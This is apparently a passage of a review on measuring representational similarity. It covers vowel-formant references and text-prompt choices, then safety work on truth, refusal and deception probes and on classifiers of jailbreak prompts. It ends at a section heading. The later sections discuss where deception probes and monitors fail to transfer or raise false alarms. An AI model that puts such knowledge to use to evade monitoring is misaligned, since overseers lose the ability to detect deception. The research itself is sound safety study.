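The vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants. The two lowest depend on the height of the tongue and how far back it is, and phoneticians have used them since the 1950s to place vowels on a plane. Standard software measures them from a recording, without using any of the models under test. An analyst can therefore use the distances between vowels on this plane as a reference, and compare them using RSA with the distances between a model's representations of the same vowels.

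Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings in fifteen languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. For each of 27 representations, they averaged the vectors within each vowel sound, then averaged the results across all the sounds in a category. They rank-correlated the cosine distances between these category averages with the distances on the plane. The table gives median scores over the languages.

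| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 1.00 |
| Eight pretrained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| Three spectral descriptions of the sound, with no training | 0.854 |
| Four audio compression models | 0.842 |
| The first four formants | 0.757 |
| Nine untrained copies of speech models | 0.502 |
| An image model shown pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 0.330 |

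Pretrained models score 0.047 higher than spectral descriptions, which is 9.4% of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The formants score 0.757 even though they include both of the reference's measurements, so processing the right information differently is enough to lower the score by about a quarter.

The reference is itself a measurement. When Khaous and Wisniewski split the recordings in half, the two halves gave almost the same distances, with a median reliability of 0.997. But this check would not detect a mistake that the software made in both halves. A model's high score also shows only that it arranges vowels as their acoustics do, and a good speech model might arrange them differently.

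### Which vowels, and how many

To test how the choice of vowels affects the result, Khaous and Wisniewski compared one pretrained model, HuBERT, with one spectral description on English. For each of several set sizes, they drew 500 random sets of vowels and measured the gap between HuBERT's score and the spectral description's. The last column gives the average number of vowels that two random sets share, calculated from the set sizes.

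| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation between sets | Vowels shared by two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 14.3 |
| 28 | 0.059 | none | 28 |

Two analysts who each drew five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, although both were trying to measure a gap of 0.0545. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral description would come out ahead in about 35% of five-vowel sets and about 10% of twelve-vowel sets.

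Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the number of vowels has no measurable effect. That is true of the average gap, but a single study uses only one set of vowels, and its result is much less predictable when the set is small. Larger sets give more predictable results partly because they overlap. Any two sets of 20 from the 28 vowels share at least 12, so their gaps have to be similar. The experiment can't show how much the gaps would differ between two sets of 20 with no vowels in common.

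Random sets may also be less sensible than those analysts pick. Keeping only sets about as spread out on the plane as real languages' vowels lowered the standard deviation for five-vowel sets from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average gap. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the plane explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore recommend listing every category in a published comparison.

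The reference does not determine which vowels to compare. If the gap is negative for five vowels, the spectral description does arrange those five better than HuBERT. But an analyst would be wrong to present this as a finding about English vowels in general, because HuBERT does better on the full set of 28.

### Filters, distances and layers

Analysts often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. Polish was the only language in which the spectral description did better, and raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds nearly closed the gap, from −0.047 to −0.002.

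Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the filter would do the most damage in Russian, which shortens and weakens many of its vowels. Russian did lose the most sounds, and its mix of vowels changed the most, but the filter's effect on the comparison was only fourth largest there. Across languages, the change in the mix of vowels hardly correlated with the effect on the comparison (0.12). An analyst therefore has to rerun the comparison to find out how a filter affects it.

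Khaous and Wisniewski compared the choices on one scale by measuring how much each changed the gap between pretrained models and spectral descriptions. They expressed these changes as percentages of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect match. On this scale, the gap itself is 9.4%.

| Choice | Change in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels (25th to 75th percentile of sets) | 10.7% | 9.5 to 12.1 |
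| Minimum length of 0 or 100 milliseconds | 8.6% | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| 28 English categories or 12 merged ones | 8.3% | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance | 7.2% | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Best layer or matched depth | −4.9% | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| Mean or median within a category | 0.8% | −2.5 to 4.0 |

The choice of vowels has the largest estimate and by far the narrowest interval. But that interval comes from repeated draws within English, while the intervals for the filter, the distance and the layer reflect variation between languages. The order of the middle rows is too uncertain to rely on.

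Khaous and Wisniewski also asked whether RSA scores rise faster than CKA scores as the number of vowels grows. The answer depended on whether they used Euclidean or cosine distance in four of five configurations.

The choice of layer matters because a deep speech model has up to 25 layers and a spectral description has only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that choosing the best layer accounts for 46% of the pretrained models' margin. They write that none of 32 paired comparisons holds when layers are matched by relative depth, but also that no baseline performs as well as a trained speech model, whether they use the best layer or match layers by depth. The second statement fits the estimate better, because removing 46% of the margin would still leave the pretrained models ahead.

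Matching depth did change the order for images. Khaous and Wisniewski used dSprites, computer-generated shapes whose position, size and other properties are known exactly. The image model ResNet-50 scored higher than the raw pixels (0.693) at its best layer (0.731) but lower at matched depth (0.605). Matched depth is not automatically fair, since useful layers may be at different depths in different models, but a leave-one-out rule for choosing layers also gave ResNet-50 0.605.

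One setting in the vowel study, numerical precision, had a right answer that needed no reference. Khaous and Wisniewski computed cosine distances with 32-bit numbers, which are too coarse when category averages point in almost the same direction. Recomputing with 64-bit numbers moved one score from 0.794 to 0.891, or 19.5% of the scale. Among the layers they reported, the largest change was 0.0066, so their conclusions held. Language models' activations are often highly anisotropic, so similar errors could affect distances computed from them.

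### Which rankings survived

Many studies claim only that one model ranks above another. The table gives the rank correlation between the orderings under two settings. The second column leaves out the untrained copies and the image model, which are easy to tell apart from the rest.

| Change | All representations | Trained and spectral only | Languages, by score | Languages, by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
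| Minimum length, 0 or 100 ms | 0.92 (eight only) | not tested | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance | 0.93 | not tested | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Two sets of 20 English vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 | | |
| Two sets of 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 | | |
| Two sets of 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 | | |

Rankings of models were mostly stable with 14 or more vowels, although the sets overlap here too. With five, they were not. Part of the reason is that $k$ categories give only $m=k(k-1)/2$ distances, and a rank correlation without ties can change only in steps of

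$$\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Five categories give ten pairwise distances, so scores can change only in steps of 0.012, about a quarter of the gap between pretrained models and spectral descriptions. This is why four models tied exactly in Spanish.

Rankings of languages were unreliable when either the filter or the distance measure changed, so a claim that a multilingual model represents Polish better than Thai could reverse. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that their data support comparisons between models but not between languages.

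The choice of measure mattered less than the long debate about it suggests. Procrustes rotates one set of points to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Among the trained and spectral representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

### From vowels to text prompts

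The vowel study tested mainly speech and audio models and no text models, so its figures don't show how large these effects are for prompts. Any study has to choose which inputs to include. If each prompt is its own point, there are no categories to merge, so grouping matters only when an analyst averages several inputs into one point, as Jeong did for each of 21 emotions.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the inputs on 16 text models. They averaged the token vectors at the second-to-last layer and used RSA to compare the models in pairs. On 150 varied sentences, the average score was 0.48. They then built groups of 50 sentences that had one property in common and averaged the scores within them:

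| What the sentences share | RSA |
|---|---|
| Task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form, with different words | 0.33 |

An analyst could therefore report 0.33 or 0.52 for the same models, layer and measure, depending on the input sentences. There is no outside reference for deciding which score is right, and the two probably measure different things. Sentences with the same grammar test how similarly the models represent differences in content, while paraphrases test this for differences in wording.

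A high score on ordinary text also doesn't show which properties of the text the models represent similarly. Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and compared its vectors with another model's vectors for altered versions. Swapping who did what to whom barely changed the score, but adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. They conclude that the shared geometry reflects logical meaning. Mean pooling may explain some of the difference, because swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" keeps all its words, whereas replacing "a person" with "nobody" changes them. It cannot be the whole explanation, because scrambling a sentence also keeps all its words, yet this lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.22.

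Absolute scores appear to depend on the inputs more than rankings do. In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. The CKA scores changed from set to set, but the patterns of similarity correlated at 0.76 on average. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues compared language models on two prompt sets and found a correlation of only 0.34. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that language models are less consistent, but the low correlation is a reason to use several prompt sets. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) does this, computing CKA separately on general text, two sets of mathematics problems and questions about truthfulness.

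### Many kinds of object or only dogs

*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper on vision models, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the images include dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier separates these categories, and this shared ability largely determines the score.

The mathematics supports this. Write the representations as $X=M+W$, where $M$ holds each image's category average and $W$ its deviation from that average. CKA compares matrices of inner products, and with $H$ for centring, these are

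$$K_c=H\,(MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top)\,H$$

If all the images belong to one category, every row of $M$ is the same and centring removes it, leaving only $HWW^\top H$.

For example, suppose two models process 1,000 images from ten equally large categories. Both models place the ten category averages in the same positions, at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. Each image lies at distance 1 from its category average, with these deviations spread over 100 other directions and unrelated between the two models. Their CKA is about 0.91. If all 1,000 images came from one category, it would be about 0.10, the value expected for unrelated representations of this kind.

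The same team used this idea to win a contest to find 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models agreed least. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* reports that they chose from 6,250 pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives, and that the average CKA between models was 0.45. The models do disagree considerably about these pictures, but the figure exaggerates how much they disagree about dogs in general, because the team searched for the images that lowered CKA most. The paper also overstates its case when it says that using only dogs removes the categorical signal entirely, since dog breeds are themselves categories that many of these models learned to tell apart.

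The right set of images depends on the claim being tested. A varied set suits a claim that models separate the same broad categories, and a narrow set suits a claim that they represent the same differences within a category. Likewise, language models could have high CKA on a prompt set that mixes recipes, legal texts and computer code, even if they differed on every distinction within a topic.

### Benchmarks with planted differences

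Researchers have also used known answers to judge the measures themselves. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a measure should react to changes that affect what a representation can do and ignore changes that don't. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those of least variance. Their threshold was the typical distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

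CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the remaining directions had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes crossed it with about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A third measure, based on the most strongly correlated directions in two representations, crossed it with about 55% deleted, but it was too sensitive to initialisation. It placed layer 7 of two differently initialised copies further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy.

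In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of their six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in models' accuracy or predictions. In the other four, the known answer comes from how the models were trained or which layers are compared. In one, they trained some models on correct labels and others on random ones, and a good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. They also tested whether measures could detect training on misleading shortcuts or altered data, and whether nearby layers scored as more similar than distant ones.

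No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even for language, it did poorly on some tests. With BERT on film reviews, its correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, and it scored 0.38 at detecting shortcuts, where 1 is perfect and the best measures reached 0.64.

The benchmark also showed that the right normalisation depends on the difference the analyst wants to detect. It includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether the analyst first scales each representation to the same overall size. On the same BERT model, the unscaled version was better at separating models trained on correct and random labels (0.86 against 0.49), while the scaled version was better at detecting altered training data (0.52 against 0.43).

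These known answers are less certain than the vowel plane. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns, and two models that behave identically may still work differently inside. Their language results come from BERT, its variant ALBERT and one model of 1.7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to classify text. The benchmark also compares measures on fixed inputs, so a highly ranked measure can still give misleading results if the prompts are poorly chosen.

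Rankings can also change with the behaviour used as the reference. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models' classifications and found that CKA and Procrustes matched them best. This result agrees with Ding and colleagues' on Procrustes but is more favourable to CKA. Researchers also use these benchmarks to promote new measures. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report leading results on ReSi for variants of CKA. One variant has an adjustable scale, which gives the analyst another setting to choose.

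### What could serve as a known answer for language models

The clearest known answers come from artificial languages, because the researcher decides what makes two inputs alike. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs such as "dark red, small circle" with an ID number. The models had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The ideal similarity between two inputs is the number of attributes they share: 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square.

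Early in training, the models' similarities followed this pattern, although nothing in the labels rewarded it. Later, the models, especially the larger ones, moved towards a geometry in which all eight labels are equally far apart. A low match late in training is therefore not a measurement error, since a model can stop representing a known relation between the inputs.

The two geometries are also easy to confuse, because inputs with the same label have the highest similarity in both. With two colours, four shapes and equal numbers of inputs per label, their similarity matrices correlate at 0.71. A model whose representations no longer reflected shared colour or shape would therefore still seem to match the ideal fairly well. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the comparison without same-label pairs.

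For models trained on ordinary text, researchers could use facts with a definite structure, such as the order of the months or the distances between cities. As with the vowel plane, the right arrangement is known independently of any model. These facts also have the same limitation, since a model can contain the information that Paris is near Brussels even if its activations for the two cities are not close together.

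Researchers can also generate data from a known model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to human similarity judgements, generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and tested whether the comparison identified the model that had produced them. A similar test for activations could take one model's vectors, add noise, drop some coordinates and check which analysis settings still identify the source among other models. This would catch settings that fail even when the answer is in the data. A setting that passes may still be wrong for some claims, because the researcher must choose which alterations count as harmless, and each choice may suit a different similarity measure.

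## Evidence from safety research: truth, refusal and deception

Safety researchers often look for a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, requests a model refuses from requests it answers, or deceptive responses from honest ones. If such a direction exists, a monitor could track how far each activation lies along it.

### How to fit a direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, take a set $T$ of true statements and a set $F$ of false ones, and compute the truth direction at layer $\ell$ as

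$$t^{\ell}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}h^{\ell}(s)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s\in F}h^{\ell}(s)$$

where $h^{\ell}(s)$ is the last token's activation. A linear probe is a classifier that searches for the weights that best predict the label. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the mean activation $\mu$ and fit a vector $w$ in

$$p(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

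The vector $w$ is then the direction.

These methods can give different directions for the same data. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, with independent noise of variance 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). Dividing each difference by its noise variance gives the direction that best separates the groups, (1, 0.01). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.71.

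The claim that a model has one direction for truth or refusal means that directions fitted on different topics, prompts or tasks are nearly parallel. Researchers test this by measuring the cosine similarity between the directions, or by checking whether a probe fitted on one dataset works on another. The two tests can give conflicting results. For example, if true statements lie near (1, 1) and false ones near (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, although their cosine similarity is 0.

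Analysts also need a baseline for interpreting a cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But if an analyst assigned the labels at random and took differences in means, the cosines between the resulting directions would have a spread of about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio. For a ratio of 20, the spread would be about 0.22.

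### Truth directions across tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics questions. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each question, another model judged whether the answer was correct, and the probe predicted that judgement from the last layer's activation at the token that ends the answer.

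Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues loosely call near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between the two sets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and success in transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounted for about 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues say the differences in direction cause the failures to transfer, but a correlation can't establish that.

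They also fitted sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. This could happen even if the tasks shared a signal, because the fitting procedure selects somewhat arbitrarily among coordinates that carry the same information. In a better test, they combined the directions from six tasks to predict correctness on the seventh. The best combination did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, which suggests that the directions differ.

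### Truth directions across layers and prompts

Poulis and colleagues studied a different kind of truth, whether a statement supplied by the analyst is correct. Their statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to counting problems about lists of cities and equations with up to three operations. They fitted a probe at the last token in every layer of four models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B.

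From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities reached almost perfect accuracy on held-out examples. When Poulis and colleagues tested them on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, where guessing gives 0.5. This means the probes ranked false statements above true ones in almost every pair. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both simple and negated statements.

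A model with two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explains this. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the average activation is

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is one that reverses under negation. The difference in means is then $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the cosine between these two differences is

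$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2+\lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. If these shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is −0.58. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, which gives a cosine of 0. In later layers the general direction dominated, so the cosine would be positive. An analyst could therefore report that the two kinds of statement have opposing, orthogonal or similar truth directions, depending only on the layer.

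The direction also depended on whether the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, the directions for the two versions were almost orthogonal. For counting and arithmetic, they were more similar in the last layers. Prompts that asked for an assessment in different words gave closely aligned directions.

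The two versions also ended in different tokens, a full stop and a colon. Poulis and colleagues repeated the comparison with both versions ending in a full stop and found consistent results in the layers where truth directions appear, so the final token does not explain the difference.

Some tasks looked more alike when the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to the three simple factual tasks when the prompts were bare statements, but its average AUROC on those tasks was 0.96 with the question added. Transfer to harder tasks remained poor. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the number of reasoning steps, but acknowledge that harder statements are also longer.

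### Why a third study found consistent directions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In a control with random weights, the probes' AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes did not create the separation.

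However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. If success on each topic were a coin flip, a model would succeed on four or more of six topics 34% of the time. The results for the smallest and largest models are more informative, because zero successes and six successes would each occur by chance only once in 64 attempts. Failure on every topic suggests that the probes systematically reversed the labels in Llama 2 7B, as they did in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

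| Study | What the label describes | Text | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Questions and answers from seven datasets | Last, or three-quarters of the way through |
| Bao and colleagues | Whether a supplied statement is true | Short facts and their negations | Where the classes are easiest to separate |
| Poulis and colleagues | Whether a supplied statement is correct | Facts, counting and arithmetic, with or without a question | All |

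Differences in the data probably explain most of the disagreement between Azizian and colleagues and Bao and colleagues. Adding "not" to a familiar fact is a much smaller change than moving from biology questions to arithmetic. The labels also differ, and a probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is correct may be detecting the model's uncertainty. The choice of layer and token is a less likely cause, because Azizian and colleagues found similar results at an earlier layer and at the second-to-last token.

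The choice of layer matters more for the claim about capability. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the general and reversing directions equally strong. For the 70B models, Bao and colleagues used layer 33 of 80, about the same relative depth. More capable models may represent truth more consistently, or the general direction may become stronger than the reversing one at an earlier relative depth in those models. Comparing the models at every layer would distinguish between these explanations.

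Du and colleagues kept more of these settings fixed. They compared base models with versions given post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They used the same prompt format for both, with four worked examples, and found highly similar truth directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on the base model was 80.9% to 98.9% accurate on the instruction-tuned model's activations across six datasets, always within four percentage points of a probe fitted on the instruction-tuned model.

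### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction underlies refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds across different reasons for refusing. They fitted eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B, for categories such as hate speech, crime, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones.

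The cosines between categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions fitted on different samples from one category were much more alike, so sampling noise explains little of the variation. This check is slightly generous, because some categories are small. There were only 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. Joad and colleagues found that the directions form two clusters, and averaging their cosines within and between the clusters gives:

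| Pair of directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same category, different samples | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Both about safety or content policy | 0.71 |
| Both about unclear requests or ones beyond the model's abilities | 0.64 |
| One from each cluster | 0.42 |

These figures depend on the choice of harmless prompts, and ten of the eleven categories used the same pool. If the average activations for two categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. Both categories' directions start from the harmless corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5, even if the categories have nothing else in common. Compared with this baseline, the typical cosine between clusters is no evidence of a shared refusal direction. The lowest cosine, −0.06, involves the one category with its own harmless prompts, so it is not directly comparable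 with the rest.

The reason for refusal mattered more to the clusters than the source of the prompts, although all four categories in the second cluster come from one dataset, CoCoNot. CoCoNot's safety category had an average cosine of 0.85 with four categories from a different safety dataset, and only 0.64 with the other CoCoNot categories. A difference in means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their topics, so these directions may still partly represent what the request is about.

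The settings also varied between models. Joad and colleagues chose layer 20 for Gemma, layer 14 for Qwen 7B, and layer 16 or 12 for Llama 3 8B, depending on the analysis. They used the last token of the prompt in Qwen, the second-to-last in Gemma, and either the second-to-last or the fifth-to-last in Llama. These tokens are all close to where the model starts its response, but "the refusal direction" does not come from the same layer and token position in each model.

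Du and colleagues also report that the refusal direction in base models, unlike the truth direction, has very low similarity to the one in post-trained models. To find a refusal direction, they computed a candidate at every layer and token position and kept the most effective one. If this procedure picks different layers or positions for two models, their directions may differ for that reason alone. Comparing the directions at matched layers and positions would separate this effect from a change due to training.

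### What explains a deception probe's performance

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much each choice affects a deception probe. They began each conversation with a system prompt telling Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive. They then supplied a factual sentence as its response and trained a probe to identify which instruction the model had received. By default, they left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the sentence was true.

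The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings, scored them on examples of deception, and calculated how much of the variance in scores each setting explained. They repeated the analysis on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training data | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

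In a balanced comparison, the share for a choice is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a(\bar s_a)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

where $\bar s_a$ is the average score of all probes with option $a$. The result depends on which options the analyst includes. Suppose two system prompts raise or lower the score by 0.10 and two layers raise or lower it by 0.02. The system prompt then accounts for 96% of the variance. If the analyst adds an early layer that lowers the score by 0.30, the system prompt's share falls to 33%, although its effect has not changed.

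Natarajan and colleagues included only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42. The low share for layer therefore means these three gave similar results, but earlier layers could have given very different ones. Their five rules for selecting tokens also overlap. For example, if each word and the full stop in "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." is one token, the sentence has ten tokens, so the rules "first five" and "all but the last five" select the same ones.

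The system prompts, by contrast, varied widely. Natarajan and colleagues generated 57 pairs, including 23 based on a taxonomy of deception. Seven of the 23 were controls for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking. If the analysis included any controls, the probes trained on them probably detected deception poorly and increased the system prompt's share. Changing the instruction from "tell a white lie" to "make up fake sources" also changes what the probe is meant to detect. Much of the 70.6% may therefore reflect differences between targets rather than uncertainty about a single target.

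The choice of prompt still matters a great deal in practice. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, but 0.374 on one in which models lie about facts they can otherwise state correctly. A prompt about giving convenient answers raised the score on that dataset to 0.697, although reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626. A single probe, chosen on a small validation sample, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797, which is optimistic because it uses the highest of many scores on each dataset. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between datasets in which prompt works best are therefore not entirely due to chance.

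### Classifying prompts by their dimension profile

Viswanathan and colleagues also used their all-token dimension estimates, which rose when they shuffled the text, to detect malicious prompts. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of its token representations at every layer, and trained a linear classifier on those estimates. Their classifier works on single prompts, unlike Fay and colleagues' topological classifier of altered inputs.

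They tested it on three collections of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the average entropy of next-word predictions read from each layer. They also ran two existing safety models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

| Collection | Dimension profile | Prediction entropy | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
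| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

Viswanathan and colleagues report 90% to 95% accuracy with GRIDE. Two other estimators gave similar results, so the accuracy did not depend much on that choice. The comparison with the safety models is less fair, because only the two classifiers trained on examples from each collection. Entropy did better than the dimension profile on two of the three collections.

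The attack collection takes its harmless examples from the Pile, a general text corpus, and its attacks from a jailbreak dataset, so a classifier could separate them by style or format without detecting malice. But the dimension classifier did transfer to the other collections, particularly when trained on the malicious or attack prompts, which suggests that it detects more than which dataset a prompt came from.

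Accuracy also varied with prompt length. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, it fell to 79% on the malicious collection and 60% on the jailbreak collection, but stayed at 89% on the attack collection. The number of tokens affects nearest-neighbour distances and therefore the estimated dimension. If malicious prompts tend to be longer or shorter than harmless ones within the chosen range, length alone could help the classifier. Matching the two groups on length would rule this out.

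### Judging a detector by its predictions

A developer might reply that these disputes about geometry do not matter if the detector works on cases it has not seen. The dimension classifier shows why this argument is appealing. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the limiting dimension of a language model's representations is zero, but the dimension estimates can still be useful inputs to a classifier because their bias may differ between malicious and harmless prompts.

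Recent deception probes also support the reply. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a large, varied set of transcripts, mostly from models other than those they tested. The most flexible probe reads many layers and tokens together, so it can work even if deception does not lie along one direction. It transferred to new settings, including agents pursuing hidden tasks, and outperformed monitors that read only the agents' actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are mostly artificial and contain little written reasoning. They also asked the model a follow-up question before reading its activations. In one environment they used a more specific question to avoid false alarms, so the result there is evidence for the probe combined with that question.

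What a held-out test can show depends on how the held-out cases differ from the training cases. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Their default probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689 across all ten. Good performance on cases like the training data therefore cannot show that a probe has found a general direction for deception.

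Analysts must also fix settings before the final test, which is difficult when they have few examples of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They used one layer per model and note that the best layer is not known in advance. With one to ten examples of spam, adding many ordinary emails to the training set raised AUROC on new emails by 0.045 on average for their five best probes. On text messages, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The better training choice therefore differs between emails and text messages, and a developer with only three known cases of deception would have none left over for comparing the options.

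Small test sets also leave the miss rate uncertain. A detector that catches ten out of ten independent held-out cases could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. False alarms are also a problem because serious deception may be rare, but Tyagi and Heimersheim, like many researchers, test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive and a detector catches 90% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

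## Multiverse studies: running every defensible setting

Most of the tests described so far changed one setting and kept the others at a default. This can miss interactions. Suppose one model scores 0.05 higher than another under the default settings, and changing either the distance or the layer alone cuts its lead to 0.03. If the two effects add up, changing both leaves a lead of 0.01, but if they interact, the other model could score higher, and neither single change would show it. A multiverse analysis would reveal the reversal because it runs every combination of settings.

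### Where the method comes from

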